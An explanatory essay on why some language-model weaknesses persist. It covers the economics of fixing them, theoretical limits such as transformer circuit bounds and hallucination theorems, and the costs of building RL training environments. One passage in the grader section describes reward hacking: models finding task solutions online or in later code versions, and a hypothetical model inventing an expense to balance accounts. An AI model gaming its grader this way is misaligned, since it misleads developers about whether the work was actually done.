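# Lasting weaknesses of language models: whether some are not worth fixing, and how they could be predicted

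## What does it mean for an improvement not to be worth its cost?

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. They are expert at some tasks but poor at others that most people find easy. Developers have fixed many of these weaknesses, but others may last because no training can fix them or because fixing them would cost more than it would earn.

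In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), the computer scientist Colin Raffel uses supersonic airliners as an example of the problem of cost. Airliners grew steadily faster until the 1960s, and Boeing treated its large subsonic jet, the 747, as a lesser project than the supersonic one it was also developing. Some sixty years later, airliners still resemble the 747. Raffel took the example from *Web Design* (2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski on the site Idle Words. Cegłowski stresses that the engineering worked. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and halved the flight time between New York and London, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). But a seat cost several times a first-class fare, partly because the aircraft burned so much fuel, and most flights were half-empty. Cegłowski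 says very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

Raffel asks when the gain from making a model larger stops justifying a cost that rises exponentially. The question is about whole models, but the same reasoning applies to a single weakness if we can say what fixing it involves.

### How developers make a language model

Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a text, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Its predictions improve as it trains on more text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. To teach a model bookkeeping this way, a developer has to build an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace with the tools of the job and a grader. Training aimed at one task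 or occupation is called targeted training. A model may also get better at bookkeeping through training on something else, which researchers call transfer.

Engineers then surround the model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold can remove a weakness without any training. For example, a model that makes mistakes in long division can pass the problem to a calculator. Raffel retells an anecdote from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's model Fable to fix a small bug in a user interface. Fable built a custom framework for running the application and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of styling code. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He did not run the comparison, but the cheapest way to fix a weakness may still be to change the scaffold rather than the model.

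### Jaggedness

Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023. It describes how AI does some work very well and other work very badly, in a pattern that does not match human intuitions about difficulty. Jaggedness means that AI's strengths and weaknesses are uneven compared with a person's.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts arranged in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try, but they passed only 80.5 to 92.4 percent of the families when they had to succeed on every repeat and every variant.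 The team kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had failed in a preliminary trial, so these figures do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. They do show that models capable of advanced mathematics still occasionally fail at tasks as simple as counting mugs.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, reproduced the effect in a small model trained on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9 percent of randomly scrambled boards, including ones not in its training data, but failed on a board one move from completion. Given a finished board, it made several moves and lost, and it assigned its early mistakes a probability above 97 percent. These failures came from the training examples. Only about one random board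 in three million is within twenty moves of its solution, so a million examples probably contained none.

### Unimprovable, uneconomic and neglected weaknesses

Here, a weakness is a task on which a model does worse than a stated reference, usually a competent person with the same information. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) sensibly counts something as a weakness only if the model fails repeatedly on tasks that share the same structure, whichever benchmark they come from.

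An *unimprovable* weakness is one that no further training or computation would remove from a given kind of system. An *uneconomic* weakness is one that developers could remove, but doing so would cost more than it is worth. A *neglected* weakness is one that would be worth removing but that developers have not yet worked on.

All three look the same on a test, because the model gets the answer wrong each time. Somebody who saw only Bhatia's model losing a finished game might conclude that such systems cannot recognise a solved puzzle, when the likelier explanation is that nobody had shown it one. A model can also fail because it puts in less effort. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) describes an experiment that put several tasks into a single prompt, after models including Claude Opus 5 had solved them one at a time. Accuracy fell substantially, even though the models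 were still able to do the tasks. They had spent fewer reasoning tokens on each one, although no instruction limited them, and accuracy fell most on tasks that needed long reasoning.

A weakness can also persist because laboratories have neglected it or haven't finished working on it, even though it can be fixed. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system. Until a laboratory works on that problem, the tasks that depend on solving it appear permanently out of reach. Mollick's example is the slide deck. Models could already select and summarise the material for a presentation, but they had to produce the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. The obstacle largely went away once Google's image generation was good enough to draw each slide as a picture.

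A task's commercial value also doesn't settle whether a weakness in it is worth fixing. Zheng, Chung and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 models excelled at open-ended professional work such as software engineering and legal drafting, and they suggest that the tasks most valuable to businesses had become better represented in the training data. If they are right, models will lag on tasks of little commercial value, sometimes because a fix would lose money and sometimes because nobody has worked out whether it would. Developers may not even know that a weakness exists. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company launched the benchmark with a three-week public contest, offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

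We can't tell the three kinds of weakness apart from the score alone. To show that a weakness can't be improved, we need an argument about what the system can compute or learn. For the other two, we need an estimate of costs and returns, and some knowledge of what developers have already tried.

### The break-even rule

Let F be the one-off cost of a fix, n the number of times people will use it, b the value it adds per use, and r the running cost it adds per use, such as the price of extra computation. The fix pays when

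n(b − r) > F.

Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of shipping form, and a fix would cost $2 million to develop (all figures here are invented). Each form read correctly saves 50 cents, but the more careful reading requires 10 cents of extra computing. The net gain is 40 cents a form, so the fix breaks even at five million forms.

A fix can fail to pay for itself in two ways. If the careful reading costs 60 cents instead of 10, the fix loses 10 cents on every form, and a larger market only increases the loss. More generally, a fix can't pay at any scale if b is no greater than r. Alternatively, the fix may gain 40 cents per form, but if there are only a million such forms during its life, the developer earns back just $400,000 of its $2 million. That fix would pay in a larger market, or if the developer could reuse the work in later models and so spread F over more years.

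Concorde had both problems. For most travellers, the hours saved were worth less than the added fare, and the minority who valued them more were too few to fill the seats. When b varies from user to user, limiting an improvement to those for whom b exceeds r avoids a loss on every use, but often leaves too few users. Language models make this limiting easy, because a user can ask for longer reasoning only on some tasks. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats such reasoning as an optional mode and derives cutoffs for when to switch it on. Some of r may also be waste. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* reports a method that cut the tokens models generate by about 43 percent while preserving accuracy.

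The comparison with the airliner is misleading in one respect, because a developer that has trained a fix into a model can supply it to every user without paying F again, whereas an airline that wants to carry more supersonic passengers must buy more aircraft. High development costs are therefore less of an obstacle for software than they were for Concorde, as long as the weakness matters to many people.

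The value b is the hardest quantity to estimate. Gans's model helps here, because it sets out what a user gains by relying on an AI system at all:

B − B₀ − cσ²,

where B is the value of a correct answer, B₀ the value of the user's best alternative, σ² the expected squared error, and c the harm done by each unit of error. Now let a fix reduce the error from σ₀² to σ₁². For somebody who already relies on the model, b is c(σ₀² − σ₁²), the harm avoided. Somebody who has so far used the alternative gains only B − B₀ − cσ₁², and gains nothing if that figure is still negative. It follows that a partial improvement on a task which nobody yet entrusts to the model can be worth zero, while the next improvement, no larger, is worth a great deal.

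Two further results in Gans bear on the rule. The first, which affects n, is that users can run into a weakness far more often than its share of a list of topics would suggest. Gans pictures the model's knowledge as a bridge with alternating spans of two metres and eight metres, where the long spans are unreliable. Only half of the spans are long, but they make up 80 percent of the distance a person walks across the bridge. The second result is that a user who can see where the model is unreliable can avoid those places and still benefit from the rest. If a warning is easy to provide and captures most of the benefit of a fix, b should count only what the fix adds beyond the warning.

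### What belongs in the one-off cost

F covers more than computers and salaries. It includes opportunity cost, the value the same staff and machines would have produced on other work. If the team that could fix the shipping forms for $2 million would produce $6 million of value on another project, then F is $6 million, and the break-even point rises from five million forms to fifteen million.

Cegłowski gives an example from Boeing. The company's top engineers had got themselves onto the supersonic project, and what he calls the B team built the 747, which went on to shape air travel. Besides the project's budget, Boeing therefore gave up whatever those engineers might have contributed to other aircraft.

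Training effort is also limited. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models jaggedness as the result of distributing that effort unevenly, so that some capacities improve sharply while others are neglected. It also allows for training on one objective to interfere with another. Any such damage is part of F, and gains that transfer to other tasks count as benefits.

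Opportunity cost also separates uneconomic weaknesses from neglected ones. If fixing a weakness would bring in more than its direct expenses but less than other work the same people could do, the weakness is uneconomic for as long as that other work lasts. It is neglected only if fixing it would bring in more than the alternatives and nobody has taken it up.

### Whose costs and benefits count

The example so far assumes that whoever pays for the fix receives the full 50 cents, but in practice the developer collects only part of it. If the developer can charge 25 cents more per form, its margin after 10 cents of computing is 15 cents, and it needs more than 13 million forms to recover $2 million. The customer keeps the other 25 cents and so benefits from the fix at any volume. Counting both parties' gains, the fix is worthwhile from five million forms upwards. Between five and 13 million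 forms, a developer that considers only its own revenue would therefore leave a worthwhile fix undone. Customers could change that by paying part of F.

A calculation for society as a whole also includes harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Supersonic aircraft produced sonic booms, and their exhaust damaged the ozone layer. Cegłowski recounts that the US Air Force flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months to confirm that the noise bothered people. Raffel names energy use as the corresponding burden of larger models. If each corrected form imposed 45 cents of harm on outsiders, society would lose 5 cents per form at any scale, while the developer still made a profit. Outsiders can also benefit, for instance when a more reliable model prevents accidents that would have harmed them.

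A forecast of what developers will do should be based mainly on the costs and benefits to them. Whether they ought to do it depends on the costs and benefits to society, and a weakness can be uneconomic to fix by one measure and well worth fixing by the other.

### Why the verdict needs a date

Every term in the rule changes over time. Raffel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose the $2 million for the shipping forms went entirely on computation and fell at that rate. After about nineteen months, the fix would cost little enough for the market of one million forms to repay it. This is optimistic, because the wages of the experts who write and check training tasks may not fall, and a trend for general performance may not hold for a particular repair. Even so, a fix that is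 uneconomic at 2026 prices may not remain so.

National Geographic reports that NASA's experimental X-59 broke the sound barrier in 2026 with what witnesses called a quiet thump, and that Boom Supersonic has flown a test aircraft faster than sound six times without an audible boom. If regulators open routes over land to such aircraft, n will grow. But fuel remains a problem, and the opportunity cost of building the airliner has risen. Much of Boom's recent work has gone into gas turbines for AI data centres, according to Ars Technica, which Slashdot quotes in *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026), and the head of United Airlines, an early customer, does not expect the airliner by its official date of 2029. Boom says the two projects help each other. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes the November test of an engine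 core that Boom plans to use in both, starting with the data centres.

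## Are there tasks that no amount of training would improve?

Falling prices can make an uneconomic fix worth paying for only if training can remove the weakness. Researchers have offered four arguments that some weaknesses can't be removed this way, concerning missing information, the amount of computation a model can do in one pass, false statements about rare facts, and habits left over from learning to predict text.

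### Missing information

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a predictor calls heads on a fraction q of the flips. Because it can't see the outcome in advance, its average success rate is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the best strategy is to call heads on every flip, which is right 60 percent of the time on average. A predictor that imitates the coin by randomly calling heads on 60 percent of flips is right only 52 percent of the time. A lucky run can beat 60 percent, but no method does so on average. If the predictor gives probabilities instead of calls, its best forecast is a 60 percent chance of heads every time, which leaves an average error of about 0.97 bits per flip, however long the model trains. Statisticians call this irreducible uncertainty.

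The error in predicting a coin flip is irreducible only relative to the information the predictor has. Liberties' *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever* attributes the error to "the absence of essential information" rather than to randomness, since somebody who knew everything relevant about a flip could predict it. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery demonstrated this in *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* (2007) with a machine that flips a coin so consistently that it always lands the same way up. In general, a predictor with information x does best by naming the most likely outcome given x, so its accuracy can't exceed the average, over all x, of that outcome's probability. Training brings a model closer to this limit, which only better information can raise.

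Training can't improve a model's performance on tasks that depend on private facts, which are the simplest case. If somebody picks a four-digit number at random and tells only a friend, any model has one chance in 10,000 of guessing it. The friend does better only because they know more, so this isn't a weakness in the sense used here. Users may still see this kind of gap as a weakness, which they can fix by telling the model what it's missing. For example, if an employee asks a model to draft a reply to a colleague but doesn't mention that the two quarrelled last week, the model will write a worse reply than the employee would have.

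In chaotic systems such as the weather, nobody has the information needed for long-range forecasts, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the useful forecast by only about ten days, and the next ten days require another thousandfold improvement. A better-trained model can make fuller use of the measurements, but past some horizon neither it nor a meteorologist can do better than predict the long-run averages.

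### Computation in a single pass

The second argument applies even when the model has all the information it needs. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and then revise all the lists together, layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each list using information from the others. A longer input increases the amount of computation done in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same, so the number of successive steps doesn't grow.

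One example is tracking a ball under shuffled cups. The ball starts under the first of five cups. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3 moves it to position 3, swapping 2 and 5 leaves it there, and swapping 3 and 4 moves it to 4. A person follows the swaps in order. A system that works on all of them at once can merge neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. That takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. No known method of practical size keeps the number of rounds fixed as the list grows.

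Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. Each gate in the circuit counts how many of its inputs are ones and checks the count against a threshold. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, but the depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, may not grow.

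The proof replaces the transformer with such a circuit. Attention mostly consists of weighted averages over all n positions, and threshold gates can add up n numbers in a fixed depth. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and so does a transformer with a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the number of digits in the network's internal values grows only as the logarithm of n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, so more exact arithmetic would not get around it.

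A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s shows that following a ball under five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no amount of training would let a transformer track the ball correctly through every possible list of swaps in a single pass. The familiar three-cup game is easier and falls within TC⁰.

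Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their bound concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, which may be very long. If a transformer could complete one round of merging in each layer, fifty layers would cover about a million billion swaps. So the theorem doesn't explain why a large model would lose track of a ball after thirty swaps. More likely, training never led it to the merging method. Theorems of this type describe what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) say that relating these theorems to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

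People face a similar restriction. Nobody can tell where the ball is by glancing at a list of a thousand swaps; they have to work down the list. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as parallel as the transformer would share its limit. That parallelism makes training on huge amounts of text affordable, so the limit may be partly a consequence of keeping training affordable.

### Writing out the steps

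A model can work down the list too, by writing the ball's position after each swap before it answers. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so a single pass can easily compute it, and the text serves as the memory that the network lacks. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the network's depth limits the number of successive computations when there is no chain of thought, whereas writing T tokens allows T of them.

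How much this adds depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out the gain for a slightly idealised transformer. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of n, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can track the cups through a list of any length. If it can grow as any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n. Kolaitis and Sengupta add that with no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program.

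Writing out the steps makes the model more expensive to run. A thousand swaps take about a thousand successive passes, whereas a direct answer takes one. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million written tokens, a thousand steps would cost one cent. But Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links takes a number of steps that grows as the square of the input length. An input of 10,000 tokens could require 100 million steps and cost $1,000, while a conventional program solves the same problem almost instantly. Merrill and Sabharwal consider such long computations "likely intractable in practice" for a large transformer.

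The cups task is no longer an example of a weakness that training can't improve, but harder problems may reveal weaknesses that are uneconomic to fix. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, an essay on the dispute over how far language models can go, compares them to insertion sort, a slow method of sorting lists. Insertion sort puts items into place one at a time and can, in principle, sort a list of any length. But for a billion items it needs on the order of a billion billion operations, while a good method needs about 30 billion. On this view, a sceptic who calls a particular task impossible for language models will usually be wrong, but could be right that it takes too much computation to be practical.

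### Where the unproved assumptions stand

Most of the impossibility results for a single pass depend on the assumption that certain classes of problems are distinct. The table lists four tasks, the assumption behind each result, and the number of written steps that would be enough to solve the task.

| Task, for inputs of any length | A single pass can't do it if | Written steps that suffice |
|---|---|---|
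| Tracking a ball under five cups | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Proportional to n |
| Finding whether a route exists through one-way links | TC⁰ ≠ NL | Proportional to n² |
| Deciding whether a set of if-then rules contradicts itself | TC⁰ ≠ P | A fixed power of n |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | No assumption needed | No efficient method known |

NL contains the problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. Both NC¹ and NL lie inside P, so proving either of the first two assumptions would also prove the third. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the third as open, so all three were. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) notes that strong lower bounds are lacking even for threshold circuits three gates deep.

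AI has since settled many related problems. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolve 372 open problems in mathematics, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. One manuscript shows that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. None of the results the blog highlights separates TC⁰ from a larger class, so the assumptions in the table probably remain unproved as of early December.

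*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that complexity theorists widely believe TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. That belief is weaker support than it was a year ago. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he says the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96. If TC⁰ does equal NC¹, shallow circuits for the cups exist, but training might never find a transformer that computes the same thing.

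One of the new results also bears on how much written working a model needs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a number of written steps proportional to the input length n isn't enough for every context-free grammar (a set of rules describing the structure of sentences or programs) unless some method can check a string against such a grammar in roughly n² time. The best method they cite takes as long as multiplying matrices. OpenAI's October result cut that to about n^2.25, which is closer to n² but still not low enough.

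Without writing out steps, a transformer cannot compute the permanent of square matrices of every size, and this result needs no unproved assumption. The permanent is calculated by multiplying together one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and adding up the products for every possible choice. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside the strictest version of TC⁰, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* places transformers inside that version. Written steps may not help much either. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the Anthropic proof shows that any circuit of additions and multiplications for the permanent must grow faster than every fixed power of the matrix's size. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ operations for an n-by-n matrix, or roughly 10³⁰ for a 100-by-100 matrix, whether a language model or an ordinary program runs them.

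P ≠ NP, if true, would likewise limit every system, whether a person, a language model or a conventional program. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can solve all problems of this type. The question was still open on December 3, when the post advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Eight days earlier, Aaronson (2026) had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off.

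### Falsehoods about rare facts

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a well-trained model can't avoid hallucinating about some arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are for people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20 percent of birthday mentions in fresh text from the same source will be new to the model. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method of estimating how much is unseen from how much appears exactly once.

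If the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in the text it learned from, about 20 percent of its birthday statements must be about birthdays it has never seen. It cannot tell which of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of those statements will be false. In general, Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the rate of falsehoods is the share of facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and some small correction terms. The bound gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, where rules determine the answer, or errors about facts that the training text repeats.

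In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues generalised the argument. Anyone can use a language model to judge whether a statement is valid, by accepting the statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore be a good judge, so where no judge can reliably tell valid statements from invalid ones, the model must generate errors. The paper showed that the model's error rate is at least about twice the judge's, again after corrections for calibration and for the number of possible wrong answers.

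Both theorems constrain a model that reproduces the patterns of its training text, which seldom contains admissions of ignorance. A model that answers "I don't know" for each unseen birthday departs from those patterns but states nothing false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the example of a system made up of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which never hallucinates if it declines every question it can't answer from these. The stranger's birthday remains unknown, but only because the information is missing. People have the same limit, and a person required to give a date for every name on a list of strangers would be wrong about as often as a model that did the same.

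"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) blames the persistence of guessing partly on how developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper proposes announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 75 percent, an error loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. OpenAI's figures from the same year show how much refusals can reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, its model o4-mini declined 1 percent of questions and got 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, and it still answered 22 percent correctly, compared with 24 percent for o4-mini.

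Another theorem applies even to models that can refuse to answer. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli imagine a list of all computable models and define a set of true answers that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, from the second model's on the second, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. But they count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, even an honest refusal. The construction also applies to every computer program, and it doesn't show that models would fail on questions anyone wants to ask.

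### Traces of next-word prediction

The last argument is that a model trained to predict text may favour probable text even when probability should not affect the answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested this with 11 tasks on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. When GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, it succeeded 51 percent of the time if the answer was a likely English sentence and 13 percent if it was an unlikely one. When it reversed a list of words, it scored 97 percent if the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent otherwise. GPT-4 also did worse on rare variants of a task, scoring 42 percent on the most common form of Pig Latin and 23 percent on an unusual one.

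An invented example shows how such errors can arise. Suppose a model's reading of a coded word favours the correct, rare word over a common one by 20 to 1, but the common word appears 100 times as often in text. If the model weighs both kinds of evidence, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for the wrong word. If it decodes more carefully, so that its reading favours the correct word by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds become 10 to 1 for the correct word. The more careful decoding corrects the error without changing the model's bias towards probable text.

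McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks and improbable answers are harder for language models, and they deliberately used plain prompts even though step-by-step prompting could raise accuracy substantially. When they repeated the work later in 2024 on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, it did much better, especially on rare variants of common tasks. It still did better on probable answers than on improbable ones, and it needed fewer reasoning tokens for them. Bhatia's puzzle model, which failed on nearly finished boards that were rare in its training data, suggests that the underlying cause is still present in 2026. But a developer can generate and automatically grade as many practice ciphers or nearly finished puzzles as it likes, and none of this work shows that training can't reduce the bias.

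People have a mild form of it as well. Proofreaders overlook misprints because they read the word they expect.

### What tools leave standing

A model that can run code can track shuffled cups, decode a cipher, reverse a list or count letters with a few lines of code. If it can search, it may find a stranger's birthday, and it can say so if it doesn't. The model must still notice that it needs a tool and use it correctly, but developers can train these skills. Even when a tool call makes a task possible, the call may not be worthwhile.

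Tools don't supply information that nobody has recorded or that the model isn't allowed to see, and they don't make a chaotic system predictable far ahead. They also can't make an intractable problem easy. A program for computing the permanent of a large matrix will be as slow if a model writes it as if a person does. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop.

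These remaining limits apply equally to people, so they don't make a model worse than a competent person with the same information. Anyone who predicts that a model with tools will remain worse than such a person at some task on a computer must base that prediction on cost, neglect, or a limit that nobody has yet proved.

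## What does it cost to train a weakness away?

To remove a weakness by targeted training, a developer builds a simulated workplace, writes tasks for the model to practise, makes a grader that the model can't cheat, runs many attempts at each task, and checks that the training hasn't made the model worse at something else. Developers publish little about what this costs them. Much of what outsiders know comes from a January 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, for which Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build these training environments.

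### Environments and tasks

To train a model to keep the books of small companies, a developer needs a copy of the accounting software in which the model can make thousands of mistakes without affecting real accounts. Environment companies hire programmers to imitate real websites, and a simple replica often costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026) in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs far more, around $300,000 according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. The blogger andersonbcdefg gives even higher prices in *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes millions. A laboratory can reuse a replica for later models. Google has an advantage because it already owns the spreadsheet and calendar software that others have to copy.

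The tasks are a separate cost. Each consists of an instruction and a way of grading the result. Most interviewees who gave a price put it between $200 and $2,000 per task, though a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Since one replica can support hundreds of tasks, the tasks may well cost more than the replica itself. For example, 300 tasks at $1,000 each cost as much as the copy of Slack.

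Much of that money pays for experts. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade training tasks, pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers by October 2026. If two-thirds of the price of a $2,000 task goes to a lawyer at that rate, it pays for three hours and twenty minutes of work. That is enough time for a contract clause but not for a lawsuit, so prices may have to rise as the tasks get longer.

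Tasks must also be the right difficulty. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. Laboratories therefore look for tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73 percent if the model succeeds 2 percent of the time, but only 6 percent if it succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. Removing a weakness therefore takes more work when the model always fails than when it sometimes succeeds, because somebody must first write easier tasks that lead up to the hard ones.

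Model developers can avoid much of this expense for programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that started from 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and kept 21,336 as usable tasks. Each one came with tests that failed before the change and passed after it, so the grader already existed. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Bookkeepers and people in most other professions don't publish their work with tests attached.

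### A grader that the model can't cheat

A model in training learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be the intended work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the score without doing that work. In coding tasks, models have looked up the solution online or found it in later versions of the same project. If a grader checks only that the totals match, a bookkeeping model might learn to balance the accounts by inventing an expense.

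Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to this kind of cheating was the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of revision. They gave no separate price for this work, but the price of the task probably includes part of it. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a 2026 ICML talk, the investor Zhan called environments made by people "gameable by construction". He prefers rewards from physical experiments. Bookkeeping has no such experiments, but a grader could compare the model's ledger with an accountant's.

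Other work is harder to grade because no program can check the result. Experts write a rubric instead, and often another model applies it. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in early 2026, so the cost of grading depends on the same hourly rates.

### Running the attempts

The best-known estimate of the computing cost comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a post on the website of their company, Mechanize. They assumed that an attempt at a typical task would soon take 500,000 tokens, valued those tokens at the $15 per million that xAI charged for its model Grok 4, and supposed that the model makes 64 attempts:

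500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480.

Laboratories use the same task in several research and production runs, and over five uses the computing costs $2,400 per task. Erdil and colleagues conclude that a laboratory that pays only $100 for a task is spending too little on it, since a poor task wastes the much larger sum spent on computing. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

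Mechanize sells RL environments, so it gains if laboratories believe this. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a much lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 per hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's 64 attempts in each of five runs make 320, which is within Redwood's range. The estimates differ on the price of an attempt, which is $7.50 in Mechanize's and at most $1 in Redwood's.

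Part of the difference comes from the number of tokens per task. Erdil and colleagues said that frontier tasks took about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, which would bring their figure down to $480 for all five runs. The rest depends on what a token costs the laboratory. The price to customers includes a profit margin, so it overstates the expense of running the machines. But if the laboratory could have sold the same computing to customers, it loses that revenue, and the customer price is about right. For a laboratory with idle machines, the lower figure is the better estimate.

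One reader of Redwood Research's post thought that even $1,000 was too low, because training might take 100 steps of 100 attempts each, or 10,000 attempts in total. However, a training step usually mixes attempts at many different tasks, so 10,000 attempts is a better estimate for a small training run than for a single task.

### An occupation that needs 1,000 tasks

These prices allow a rough estimate for a whole occupation, such as bookkeeping. It rests on the following assumptions:

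- The occupation needs 1,000 tasks. This number is invented, and nobody has shown that it is enough.
- The developer pays $200 to $2,000 for each task, including its grader.
- An attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens are worth $15.
- The model makes 64 attempts at each task in each of five runs.
- Every task turns out to be usable, and the training works.

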